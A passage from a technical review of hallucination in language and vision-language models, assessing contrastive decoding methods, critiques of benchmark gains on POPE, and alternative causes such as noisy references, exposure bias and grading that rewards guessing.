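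Ling and colleagues also used six automatic faithfulness metrics. One of them, CoCo, makes the evaluation partly circular, because CoFactSum promotes words that become less likely when the article is masked, and CoCo gives higher scores to those same words. The average of the other five metrics still rose on XSum, from 19.6 to 22.1, mostly because of two metrics that extract facts from the texts and compare them.

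A more serious problem appears when the two subtracted runs are tested separately.

| Version | ROUGE-L | QAGS | Fact match, first metric | Fact match, second metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 39.06 | 21.29 | 5.71 | 3.77 |
| Masked article only | 38.50 | 21.68 | 5.97 | 4.36 |
| Retrained copy only | 37.89 | 22.95 | 7.29 | 7.70 |
| Both | 37.23 | 23.44 | 9.84 | 8.96 |

Of the two runs, the masked-article run is closer to a run with no source, and subtracting it alone hardly helps. Most of the gain depends on the copy trained to predict from the wrong parts of the article, which may work by penalising the use of irrelevant passages. When Ling and colleagues replaced the changing mask with one that hid the whole article, the average of ROUGE-L and faithfulness was 24.63, compared with 24.66 without subtraction. So CoFactSum makes summaries more faithful, but this improvement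 is weak evidence that the prior was making them unfaithful.

Subtracting more of the prior steadily lowered ROUGE-L. Faithfulness rose at first and then fell, presumably because many of the correct words also come from the prior.

### Contrastive decoding, and one choice of token

Most other methods use contrastive decoding, which subtracts logits instead of probabilities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a version for text called context-aware decoding, which gives each token the score

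(1 + a) × normal score − a × no-source score

If a is zero, nothing changes. In terms of probabilities, the result is proportional to

P(with source) × [P(with source) / P(without source)]ᵃ

so a token gains if the source made it more likely.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model LLaMA still answered "Two", which was correct until 2022. The table applies the formula to invented probabilities, treating "1978" as a single token. The last three columns show the result before rescaling the probabilities to add up to one.

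| Answer | With document | Without document | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Three | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 6.40 |
| 1978 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 100 |

At a = 0.5, "Three" overtakes "Two". At a = 2, the highest-scoring token is "1978", to which the model gave a probability of only 1%. "1978" doesn't answer the question, but it scores highest because the document makes it a hundred times more likely.

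Subtracting plain probabilities, as CoFactSum does, avoids this. Subtracting half the no-source probability gives "Two" a score of 0.10, "Three" 0.35 and "1978" 0.01. Image methods usually still subtract logits but add a plausibility constraint, which discards any token whose normal probability is less than some fraction of the top token's. With the common setting of a tenth, the cut-off here is 0.05, so "1978" is discarded.

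### The prior keeps its full weight

People usually describe this formula as subtracting the prior, but Bayes' rule suggests a different description. Since the normal odds are the prior odds times the evidence, the formula produces odds of

prior odds × evidence¹⁺ᵃ

Contrastive decoding leaves the prior odds unchanged and gives the evidence more weight. In the factory example, the prior odds are 20 to 1 for South Korea, and the evidence favors France by 5 to 1. Setting a = 1 raises the evidence to 25 to 1, so the final odds favor France by 1.25 to 1. When contrastive decoding improves a model's answers, weak use of the source therefore explains the improvement at least as well as an excessive prior does.

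If the article doesn't mention the location, the evidence ratio is 1 to 1, and it stays 1 to 1 when raised to any power. South Korea therefore remains 20 times as likely as France. Shi and colleagues note in a footnote that the formula changes nothing if the source has no bearing on the next token. This is a limitation because the prior seems to mostly fill gaps.

The method can still help if the model can continue the sentence with something the article supports. One XSum article reported the death of the Irish actor Lally. Normal decoding produced "Westminister actor Pat Lally" and said he was 82, while context-aware decoding mentioned two programmes he was known for, both of which were in the article. Once a summary contains the word "aged", subtraction can't supply an age that the article never gave, but it can make the model more likely to write "best known for" instead of "aged".

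### Results on text

Shi and colleagues tested summarization and question answering. FactKB is an automatic measure of factual consistency. The altered passages come from Longpre and colleagues. In the proverb test, the model must give a familiar saying an unfamiliar ending, such as "Better late than early". All figures are scores out of 100.

| Test | LLaMA-30B, normal | LLaMA-30B, contrastive | FLAN-T5 11B, normal | FLAN-T5 11B, contrastive |
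|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries, FactKB | 47.7 | 66.4 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| Questions, original passages | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| Questions, altered passages | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| Altered proverbs | 25.8 | 50.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |

The gains for LLaMA were large. FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions, had much less room to improve and did slightly worse on the original passages. In a third model family, OPT, larger models gained more on altered passages and proverbs, but not on news summaries.

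Later work found drawbacks in longer texts. *CoCoLex* (2025) reports that context-aware decoding improved short answers about legal contracts but struggled to keep long legal texts fluent and coherent. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025), judges rating chatbot replies for creativity preferred a competing method 5.5 times as often as context-aware decoding, but only 1.25 times as often as greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The extra run also slows generation. *SFAD* (2026) measured context-aware decoding and two related methods at 0.52 to 0.82 times normal speed.

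### Dialogue and captions

Some methods use the same causal vocabulary but remove something other than the prior. *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies chatbots that retrieve background knowledge before replying. Its method subtracts a run that keeps that knowledge and the user's latest question but drops the earlier conversation. That run produces what the retrieved text would prompt the model to write regardless of the earlier conversation, so it combines the prior with irrelevant source content.

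Annotators marked 38.95% of replies from GLM, a Chinese language model, as containing false information without the subtraction and 17.33% with it. Vague replies hardly became more common, so the improvement didn't come just from leaving out facts. In free conversations with people, the drop in false information was smaller, from 0.226 to 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight of the subtraction falls from 1 at the first token to 0.3 at the second and 0.09 at the third, so nearly all of the improvement must come from how a reply begins.

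*See or Guess* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead changed how captioning models are trained. The method blacks out part of a photograph, such as a black poodle, and trains the model to give "black poodle" a much lower probability for the altered picture. On such pictures, one model's rate of naming absent objects fell from 20.45 to 19.64, a small gain for a method aimed at this error.

### Shifting answers towards "yes"

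Contrastive decoding became especially popular for images after *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023). Visual contrastive decoding adds noise to the picture for the second run. With the picture mostly obscured, the model should rely on its prior, so subtracting this run should remove the prior's contribution.

The main test was POPE. Half of its questions are about objects that are present, so always answering "yes" scores 50%. On one of the hardest sets, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.1%. However, the paper's precision and recall figures imply that LLaVA wrongly answered "yes" for about 29% of the absent objects before the correction and 37% after it. Accuracy rose only because the model also recognised more of the objects that were present. For Qwen-VL, the rate of wrong "yes" answers rose from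 about 20% to 24%, although for InstructBLIP it fell from 43% to 36%.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) explain the shift in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. With the noisy picture, LLaVA mostly answered "no" because the noise hid the object. Subtracting that run's output, which favours "no", pushes the final answer towards "yes". This helps if the model was answering "no" too often and hurts otherwise.

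Yin and colleagues invented two sham methods to show how little this has to do with hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. The table gives LLaVA's results with greedy decoding on an easy set of questions and a hard one.

| Method | Easy set, accuracy | Easy set, "yes" answers | Hard set, accuracy | Hard set, "yes" answers |
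|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 53.9% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 80.5% | 55.9% |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

The cruder sham beats visual contrastive decoding on the easy set, and both methods reduce performance on the hard set. Most of the gain from Niu and colleagues' earlier subtraction method also came on yes/no questions, so a similar shift may have contributed to that gain.

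### Gains from near-greedy decoding

Yin and colleagues found that the plausibility constraint was another cause of the reported gains. Many papers introducing these methods compared them with random sampling. In one case, LLaVA was asked whether a picture contained a mobile phone, and it gave "no", the right answer, a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling therefore gives the wrong answer about once in eleven tries. The constraint discards any answer less than a tenth as probable as the most likely one. The threshold here is 9.12%, so the constraint removes "yes" and guarantees the right answer without any subtraction.

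On the easy set, sampling scored 83.6%, sampling with the constraint alone 85.4%, greedy decoding 87.1% and visual contrastive decoding 87.8%. The constraint therefore accounts for 1.8 of the 4.2 points that visual contrastive decoding gained over sampling, and the shift towards "yes" probably accounts for much of the rest. Yin and colleagues' claim that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gains is too strong for this set. It is about right for the hard set, where sampling scored 75.1%, sampling with the constraint 76.3% and visual contrastive decoding 76.4%.

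The choice of baseline matters for other methods too. Zhou and colleagues' baseline on the easiest POPE set was 83.5%, almost identical to Yin and colleagues' figure for sampling. Greedy decoding might therefore have achieved most of the gain that Zhou and colleagues got from scrambling the attention. Cheng and colleagues' baseline for route gating, 81.4%, also looks low for greedy decoding, though their questions may have differed.

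A shift towards "yes" can't improve captions, and with greedy decoding, visual contrastive decoding raised the share of captions naming an absent object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

### Testing the correction itself

A correction could be imprecise on average and still suppress hallucinations more than correct answers. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5's answers to 9,000 POPE questions. The model answered "yes" for 257 absent objects and 3,453 present ones. For each answer, they measured how much the correction changed the log odds of "yes" over "no".

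They compared visual contrastive decoding with two other methods. Instruction contrastive decoding keeps the picture but adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding keeps only the image tokens that seem least useful. The AUC in the table is the chance that the correction pushes a randomly chosen hallucinated "yes" further towards "no" than a randomly chosen correct "yes".

| Method | AUC | Average shift, hallucinated | Average shift, correct | Hallucinated answers pushed towards "yes" |
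|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| Instruction contrastive | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| Self-introspective | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

Visual contrastive decoding has an AUC of 0.523, which can't be distinguished from the 0.5 expected by chance. It also moved 96.5% of the hallucinated answers in the wrong direction, so a stronger version would only make the model more confident in them. The other methods do better than chance but aren't much more useful. Self-introspective decoding also pushes hallucinations towards "yes", though less than it pushes correct answers, and the shifts from the misleading instruction are much smaller than the typical margin of 3.16.

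The test could detect a useful correction, since an artificial one, built from a classifier that estimated whether the object was present, reached an AUC of 0.885. Bendre and colleagues then replaced each method's shifts with their average, so that every question got the same shift. For visual contrastive decoding, accuracy rose from 85.04% to 86.48%. Any information about hallucination would have to be in the variation between questions, and that variation was making the results worse.

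They also ran the methods on captions. The table gives the share of captions that named an absent object.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Self-introspective | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding does best on all three models. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the visual contrastive correction with random noise of similar size, LLaVA's hallucination rate was 51.4%, better than the 57.2% with the real correction. The noise was small enough that it would seldom change which token was chosen, so this version was probably close to using the constraint alone. The comparison counts against the real correction, but it doesn't show that noise reduces hallucination.

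### What a noisy picture leaves behind

These results damage the case for visual contrastive decoding, but they are weaker evidence about the language prior, because the subtracted run didn't isolate the prior. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal representation whether the object was in the picture, and it still reached an AUC of 0.777 when the model was given the noisy picture. Information present in both runs tends to cancel in the subtraction, so the correction contains less of it.

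The run with the misleading instruction encoded the object almost as well as the normal run, with a classifier score of 0.940. Bendre and colleagues write the same of the corrupted runs in general, which overstates the result for the noisy picture. With the clear picture, the classifier reached 0.958 as early as the eighth layer, so the noise had removed a good deal of the information about the object.

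Another problem is that noise can act as evidence that an object is absent. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a clear picture. As they added noise, the count fell to three, then two, then none. Visual contrastive decoding still gave four. A picture too noisy to show any fruit provides some reason to answer "none", whereas a model with no picture would have to guess from the question. Subtracting the model's output for the noisy picture can therefore favour "yes" whether or not the object is there.

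Yin and colleagues conclude that the underlying assumption is wrong and that many hallucinations come from failing to connect a concept, such as "uncut", with the picture. That is plausible for the fruit, but their experiments don't establish it in general. The experiments do show that the POPE gains can't be used as evidence that the prior caused the errors. To test the prior, a researcher would have to withhold the picture without telling the model, and check whether the objects it wrongly reports are the ones it would have guessed without the picture. None of the three methods that Bendre and colleagues tested removes the picture, and their analysis of the yes/no corrections covers only one model, from 2023.

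### Real objects against absent ones

The nearest thing to a reply came in November 2026, when Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, accepted most of the criticism of the old tests and proposed a different one. They wrote multiple-choice questions for 2,000 photographs. Each question offered one object that was in the picture and four that weren't, some of them chosen because they often appear alongside the objects in the picture. "Yes" is not an option, so a model can't favour it, and they recorded the logits before applying any constraint.

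The correction helps if it raises the real object's score more than the scores of absent objects. If it raises the real object's score by 3 and an absent object's by 2, the real object gains on the absent one even though both scores rise. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The "favoured" column is the share of questions on which the real object's score gained on the average score of the absent objects.

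| Method | Real object favoured | Accuracy, a = 1 | Accuracy, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Visual contrastive | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Instruction contrastive | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Self-introspective | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Visual contrastive decoding also fails this test, and strengthening it makes the results worse. AvisC, which uses attention to decide how to alter the image representation in the second run, moved all four models tested in the right direction on at least 92% of these questions. It also passed the check on yes/no questions that visual contrastive decoding fails, because LLaVA recognised more of the present objects (76.0% against 74.4%) and wrongly reported fewer absent ones (7.0% against 8.1%).

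Bendre and colleagues' own appendix contains some support for this. Among the ten likeliest tokens at each step of a caption, self-introspective decoding raised objects in the image more than absent ones, on average, for all three models. They counted how often each kind went up or down, which doesn't show how much each changed. On the two newer models, however, the constraint alone produced better captions than self-introspective decoding.

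The claim that contrastive decoding never targets hallucination seems wrong, though it holds for the best-known method. It is unclear whether AvisC works by removing a prior. Its second run still receives an altered form of the picture, and by the formula above, subtracting that run would strengthen the visual evidence. Some of the gain may also come from the question format. InstructBLIP-13B scored 21.8% without correction, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and AvisC raised this to 39.8%. A model that prefers certain answer options will do so in both runs, and subtraction would cancel that preference.

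### The same questions about text

The critics' objections to the picture results can also be raised against the text results, but Shi and colleagues' tests with altered passages hold up fairly well. They used greedy decoding with and without the correction, so the gain can't come from avoiding unlucky random samples. The answers were names and phrases, so the correction couldn't raise scores by favouring "yes". The second run had no passage, so it comes much closer to isolating the prior than a run with a noisy picture does. LLaMA-30B's rise from 9.6% to 37.7% is therefore better evidence than anything from POPE that subtraction can help a model follow a source over its stored knowledge.

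This still doesn't show that an excessive prior was the original fault. LLaMA also improved by 10 points on the original passages, where the passage and any correct stored knowledge agree. There, the correction must have helped the model use the passage, or at least give its answer in the expected form, as one would expect from a formula that multiplies the evidence.

The summary results are less secure. Shi and colleagues generated the summaries by random sampling, both with and without the correction, and report no greedy baseline. Increasing the weight of the evidence usually concentrates the probability on fewer tokens, so sampling would draw fewer unlikely words even if the correction had no special effect on hallucinations. The size of that contribution is unknown. A greedy baseline would help to measure it, as would a control that concentrates the probabilities equally without using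 a no-source run.

The choice of second run also needs a control. For question answering, *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* uses irrelevant passages in that run instead of leaving the passage out. Testing both methods on the same summaries would show how much the gain depends on that choice.

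## Other causes that produce the same errors

Subtracting the output of a run without the source can make a model follow its source more closely even if an excessive prior did not cause its errors. At least five other causes could produce the same errors. The model may have learned from training examples that contain unsupported details. It may misread the source or fail to process it at all. It may build on its own earlier mistakes, or its training may have rewarded guessing.

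Some of these causes are alternatives to the prior, while others explain why the prior produced an error. If a model attaches a fact from the article to the wrong person, the error can come from the source alone. But if a model invents a person's age because training examples taught it to include ages, the invented age still comes from the prior.

### Learning to add details

Developers train a summariser to imitate human-written summaries, called references. In XSum, each reference is the sentence a BBC journalist wrote to introduce the article, and it often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check 500 of these references along with the models' summaries.

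| Written by | Adds something | Misrepresents something | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Pretrained summariser | 64.1% | 16.9% | 73.1% |
| Three summarisers without pretraining | 63.3–71.5% | 17.7–19.9% | 75.3–79.3% |

The models added unsupported details slightly less often than the journalists did, so imitation alone could explain how often the models added them. Imitation also helps explain why most of the models' additions were false. The journalists presumably knew the facts they added, but a model can learn that summaries tend to give someone's age without learning that person's age. Imitation can't explain the misrepresentations, which were more than twice as common in the models' summaries as in the journalists'.

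Chatbots show the same problem. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) examined three datasets in which people chat about a topic using a supplied passage. They fine-tuned three models on each dataset and checked the models' replies. The table gives the share of replies with unsupported content.

| Replies by | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
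|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA (based on BART) | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL (trained to stay close to the passage) | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

In Wizard of Wikipedia, about half of the people's unsupported replies expressed personal opinions or experiences. On all three datasets, GPT-2 and DoHA gave unsupported replies more often than the people whose replies they were trained on. CTRL gave far fewer on one dataset, but 42% of its replies there were faithful and unhelpful, mostly because it copied long stretches of the passage. The comparison with people isn't exact, because the human replies came from the training data and the models' replies from the test data. Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons for the increase, including random sampling and biases from pretraining, but they didn't measure how much each contributes.

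In a follow-up experiment, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022, *FaithDial*) paid crowd workers to edit the reference replies in the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations so that the passage supported every reply. In one conversation, someone afraid of sharks asked whether the other speaker surfed, and the original reply was "I absolutely love to surf". The edited reply explained that a virtual bot can't surf, then gave a fact from the passage. Of 500 edited replies checked, 94.4% were faithful.

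Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of T5 on the original conversations and another on the edited ones. Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of the first model's replies and 23.2% of the second's. The two copies had the same pretraining, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning data. The effect also carried over to other datasets. On TopicalChat, for example, the model fine-tuned on the edited conversations hallucinated in 41.0% of its replies, compared with 71.4% for a T5 model fine-tuned on TopicalChat itself.

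With clean references, the model's error rate was still 23.2%, about four times the rate in the edited replies. An automatic checker put the model's rate at 4.3%, but the researchers had trained the checker on the same edited data. Besides removing unsupported details, the edits gave T5 many examples of admitting that the passage didn't answer a question, so some of the improvement may come from learning to admit this instead of guessing.

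These results are evidence against pretraining as the only source of the harmful prior, but not against the prior as a cause of hallucination. A model fine-tuned on noisy references would probably predict the same kinds of detail even without a source document, just as the summariser that Xu and Durrett studied learned XSum's stock phrase about letters from African journalists.

Noisy references can also make a model rely more on its prior. When a reference contains a fact missing from the article, the model can get better at predicting that fact only by relying on something other than the article. Longpre and colleagues' question-answering model likewise relied more on memory after training on passages that often lacked the answer. Pretraining still seems to affect which errors appear, since Ladhak and colleagues found that cleaner fine-tuning data reduced nationality errors without changing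 which names caused most of them.

### Additions that are true

Just over half of the unsupported names and numbers that Cao and colleagues found in BART's summaries were true. To find out where BART had learned them, they trained two models to fill in a missing name, one on XSum and the other on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. For many of the true additions, the XSum model gave the name a high probability and the other model gave it a very low one.

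They then retrieved the ten most similar training documents from each dataset. Names that the XSum model strongly favoured appeared in an average of 2.19 of the ten XSum documents and 0.77 of the ten from the other dataset. Names that it didn't favour appeared about equally often in both. Much of the knowledge therefore seems to come from fine-tuning, although the second model's low probabilities could also reflect its training on summaries that add less information.

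Cao and colleagues also built a classifier to separate true names from false ones. Its inputs were the name's probability without the article, its probability with the article, and whether the name appeared in the article. It scored 81.8 out of 100. Removing the first input lowered the score only to 80.1, while removing the second lowered it to 70.3. So the strength of the prior alone is a poor guide to whether a detail is true. The article matters more, probably because it helps the model retrieve the right stored fact, as it did with "UCI".

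This creates a problem for methods that subtract the prior, since true and false additions both draw on training. Cao and colleagues instead used their classifier to penalise false names in the references during training. The share of names judged true rose from 82.8% to 92.5%, while true additions stayed about the same (21.4% before and 22.4% after). These figures are less convincing because they come from the same classifier, but DAE, a separate metric, also rose from 34.6 to 40.8. It seems possible to reduce false additions without stopping a model from adding true facts it learned in training. Whether the true additions should stay depends on the task, since they may help someone reading the news but don't belong in a record of what a patient told a doctor.

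### Misreading the source

A model can also use the source but misinterpret it. BART probably made this kind of error when it wrote that Charlotte Dujardin was retiring, when it was actually her horse. In terms of Bayes' rule, the evidence strongly favors the wrong word, so the model can make the mistake even with a reasonable prior.

Removing the source's sentences about the horse's retirement should distinguish misreading from an excessive prior. The error should disappear if BART misread those sentences and persist if the prior supplied the retirement.

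Ling and colleagues tried to show that irrelevant passages cause errors by forcing PEGASUS to attend to increasing amounts of text that its attention scores marked as irrelevant. The summaries scored steadily lower on two metrics that compare their facts with the article. But the change also made the model attend less to the important text, so the language prior could have caused the errors instead. A better test would be to check whether the new errors contained material from the irrelevant passages, as the summary about a boy who "hit one run" apparently did.

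Making a model rely more on its source may replace one kind of error with another. Maynez and colleagues tested four summarisers, one of which can copy words directly from the article. Of the four, it was the least likely to add information that was not in the article (63.3% of summaries) but the most likely to misrepresent what was there (19.9%), though only by a small margin.

Additions also seem to have become less common in stronger models. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined hallucinated statements in summaries by the more capable models it tested. Only 17 were additions, and 11 of those came from one small model, OLMo 7B Instruct. The contradictions often involved wrong names or wrong claims about what someone did. These results don't prove that misreading has become the main cause, because a prior that overrides the source also produces contradictions.

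### Failing to take the source in

Sometimes the needed information never reaches the part of the network that writes the answer, or reaches it in a form that is hard to use. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, although the word was in the question. Language models receive tokens instead of letters, and they might receive this word as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

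The model may also replace a word while reading. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish words in their input from words they generated. In one experiment, the best predictor of a wrong answer was whether the model had already substituted its own word for the one in the input. Such an error starts with misreading the input, but a researcher who looked only at the final answer would conclude that the model had confused the two sources.

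A failure of perception often produces this kind of error only in combination with the language prior, as Rohrbach and colleagues' experiment with withheld visual features suggests. In these cases perception is what needs fixing, even though the prior supplies the word.

This is a serious problem for the no-source run. If the model failed to take in the source, removing the source should change very little, and a strong prior will seem to have overridden it. To separate the two causes, researchers can make the source easier to read without changing its content, for instance by spelling out a word or enlarging part of a picture. They can also check, as Vo and colleagues did, whether a simple classifier can recover the missing fact from the network's internal values.

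### Building on earlier mistakes

During ordinary training, a model only continues correct text, but in use it continues its own words, which may be wrong. This mismatch, called exposure bias, can make a model rely too heavily on the preceding words.

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a German–English system on medical texts and tested it on other subjects, including law, film subtitles and the Koran. Human raters counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. With the better of two standard training set-ups, 1% of translations of medical texts were hallucinations, compared with 33% of translations of texts on other subjects. For example, the system translated a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines."

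That sentence clearly comes from the prior, since it is a standard warning in medicine leaflets. Wang and Sennrich explain why the system kept going once it had started. They measured the probabilities it gave to correct translations and to unrelated medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar subjects, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the system gave the next word of an unrelated sentence about the same probability as the next word of the correct translation.

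Continuing with minimum risk training, which Voita and colleagues also tested, reduced hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects from 33% to 26%. It also increased the advantage of correct translations over irrelevant sentences at later words. Exposure bias therefore seems to be a partial cause, although the new training also changed the training objective.

The remaining 26% must have other causes. The original system had the same exposure bias on medical texts but almost never hallucinated there. It gave the opening words of a correct medical translation a much higher probability than those of an unrelated sentence, so it rarely started with the wrong words. Exposure bias mainly worsens errors that have another cause, such as poor processing of unfamiliar text.

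Wang and Sennrich also varied how many partial translations the system kept while it searched for the most probable complete one. Hallucinations rose from 27% of translations when it kept one to 39% when it kept 50. The more thorough search made the problem worse because the system often gave hallucinations a higher overall probability than better translations.

A more recent experiment, *From Architecture to Output* (2026), interrupted this process directly by replacing the first error in long answers that three chat models gave about obscure subjects. Later errors fell by half, whether or not the replacement was true. The models rarely had the knowledge to answer correctly, so the first error came from that gap, and about half of the later errors depended on the model's own wording of the first. These models had no source text, so the proportion could be quite different when a model summarizes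 a document.

Exposure bias doesn't compete with the prior. It helps explain why the words so far outweigh the source.

### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing discourage models from leaving out details that the source doesn't give. They also argue that some errors would occur even if the training data contained no false statements.

Their argument starts from an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. The test for this task contains equal numbers of true statements and random errors. A language model can act as the judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

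share of generated text that is wrong ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged

If a model misjudges 10% of statements, at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong. The exact bound subtracts two corrections from this figure. One is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining.

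Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when it was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It evidently did not strongly favor any of those dates, just as BART did not strongly favor most of the false names in its summaries.

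Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests give no credit for that. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers simply as right or wrong and give nothing for abstaining. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.05, compared with zero for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

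p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so at p = 0.8 the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and the model should abstain.

The paper supports this explanation with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but has no experiment that changes the grading and measures the effect on hallucination. It is also mostly about questions that models answer from memory. Abstaining should be easier in summarisation, because a model can usually leave out a detail such as someone's age without admitting ignorance. But if the reference summary gives an age that the article lacks, a metric such as ROUGE gives a higher score for a correct guess and deducts little for a wrong one. Noisy references and the incentive to guess can therefore reinforce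 each other.

If the incentive to add details matters, a model should add fewer of them when omissions are penalized less, even if its predictions without the source stay the same. The FaithDial results are consistent with this. On 200 questions that the passage couldn't answer, a model trained on the edited conversations replied appropriately 83.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for one trained on the originals. The two models also differed in training method, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the edits.

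### Telling the causes apart

The table sets out what each explanation implies for a particular wrong word. The middle column refers to a no-source run.

| Cause | Is the word still likely without the source? | What should remove the error |
|---|---|---|
| Associations from pretraining | Usually | Changing the name or topic that triggers them |
| Noisy references | Usually, in the fine-tuned model | Fine-tuning on clean references |
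| Misreading | Usually not | Removing or rewording the misread passage |
| Failure to take the source in | Usually | Presenting the same content more clearly |
| Earlier mistakes | Usually | Correcting the first mistake |
| Rewards for guessing | Often, though perhaps only weakly | Giving credit for omission |

The no-source run mainly separates misreading from the other causes, though it can mislead even there, as the "UCI" example showed. Testing for the remaining causes requires experiments that change the training, how the source is presented, or the earlier words.

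Studies of a model's internal values face a similar limit. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trains simple classifiers to tell whether an answer draws on the prompt or on stored knowledge. Models made more errors when they drew on the wrong one, especially if the prompt was misleading. But drawing on the right one didn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can use the prompt and still misread it.

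*PRISM* (2026) compares two kinds of failure that occur when a model's stored knowledge conflicts with the text it is given. When the model relied on stored knowledge despite correct evidence, its attention was spread thinly and missed the relevant words. When it followed a misleading passage, its attention was concentrated on the wrong words. The first pattern suggests that poor reading and a strong prior often occur together, although attention weights alone can't establish which came first.

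*From Architecture to Output* comes closer to a causal test by comparing five pairs of models with similar sizes and training data, one with attention and one without. The models without attention failed to recall facts just as often, but they were less likely to repeat misleading information from the prompt. The comparison accounted for differences in reading ability and prior knowledge. Missing knowledge and misleading input therefore seem to cause errors through at least partly separate mechanisms.

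The percentages of errors due to each cause, such as noisy references or exposure bias, need not add up to 100%, because some errors require two causes at once. Suppose that out of 100 invented details, 30 depend only on noisy references, 20 depend only on rewards for guessing, 40 require both, and 10 depend on neither. Cleaning the references would remove 70 and changing the rewards would remove 60, which adds up to 130. The same interaction makes the effects of the source and the prior hard to separate.

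To measure the overlap, researchers would have to clean the references and penalise wrong guesses, both separately and together. They could fine-tune four copies of one summariser, on noisy or clean references and with or without the penalty, and give them all the same articles. Running each copy again without the articles would then show whether the errors fell because the prior had changed or because the model had learned to leave things out.
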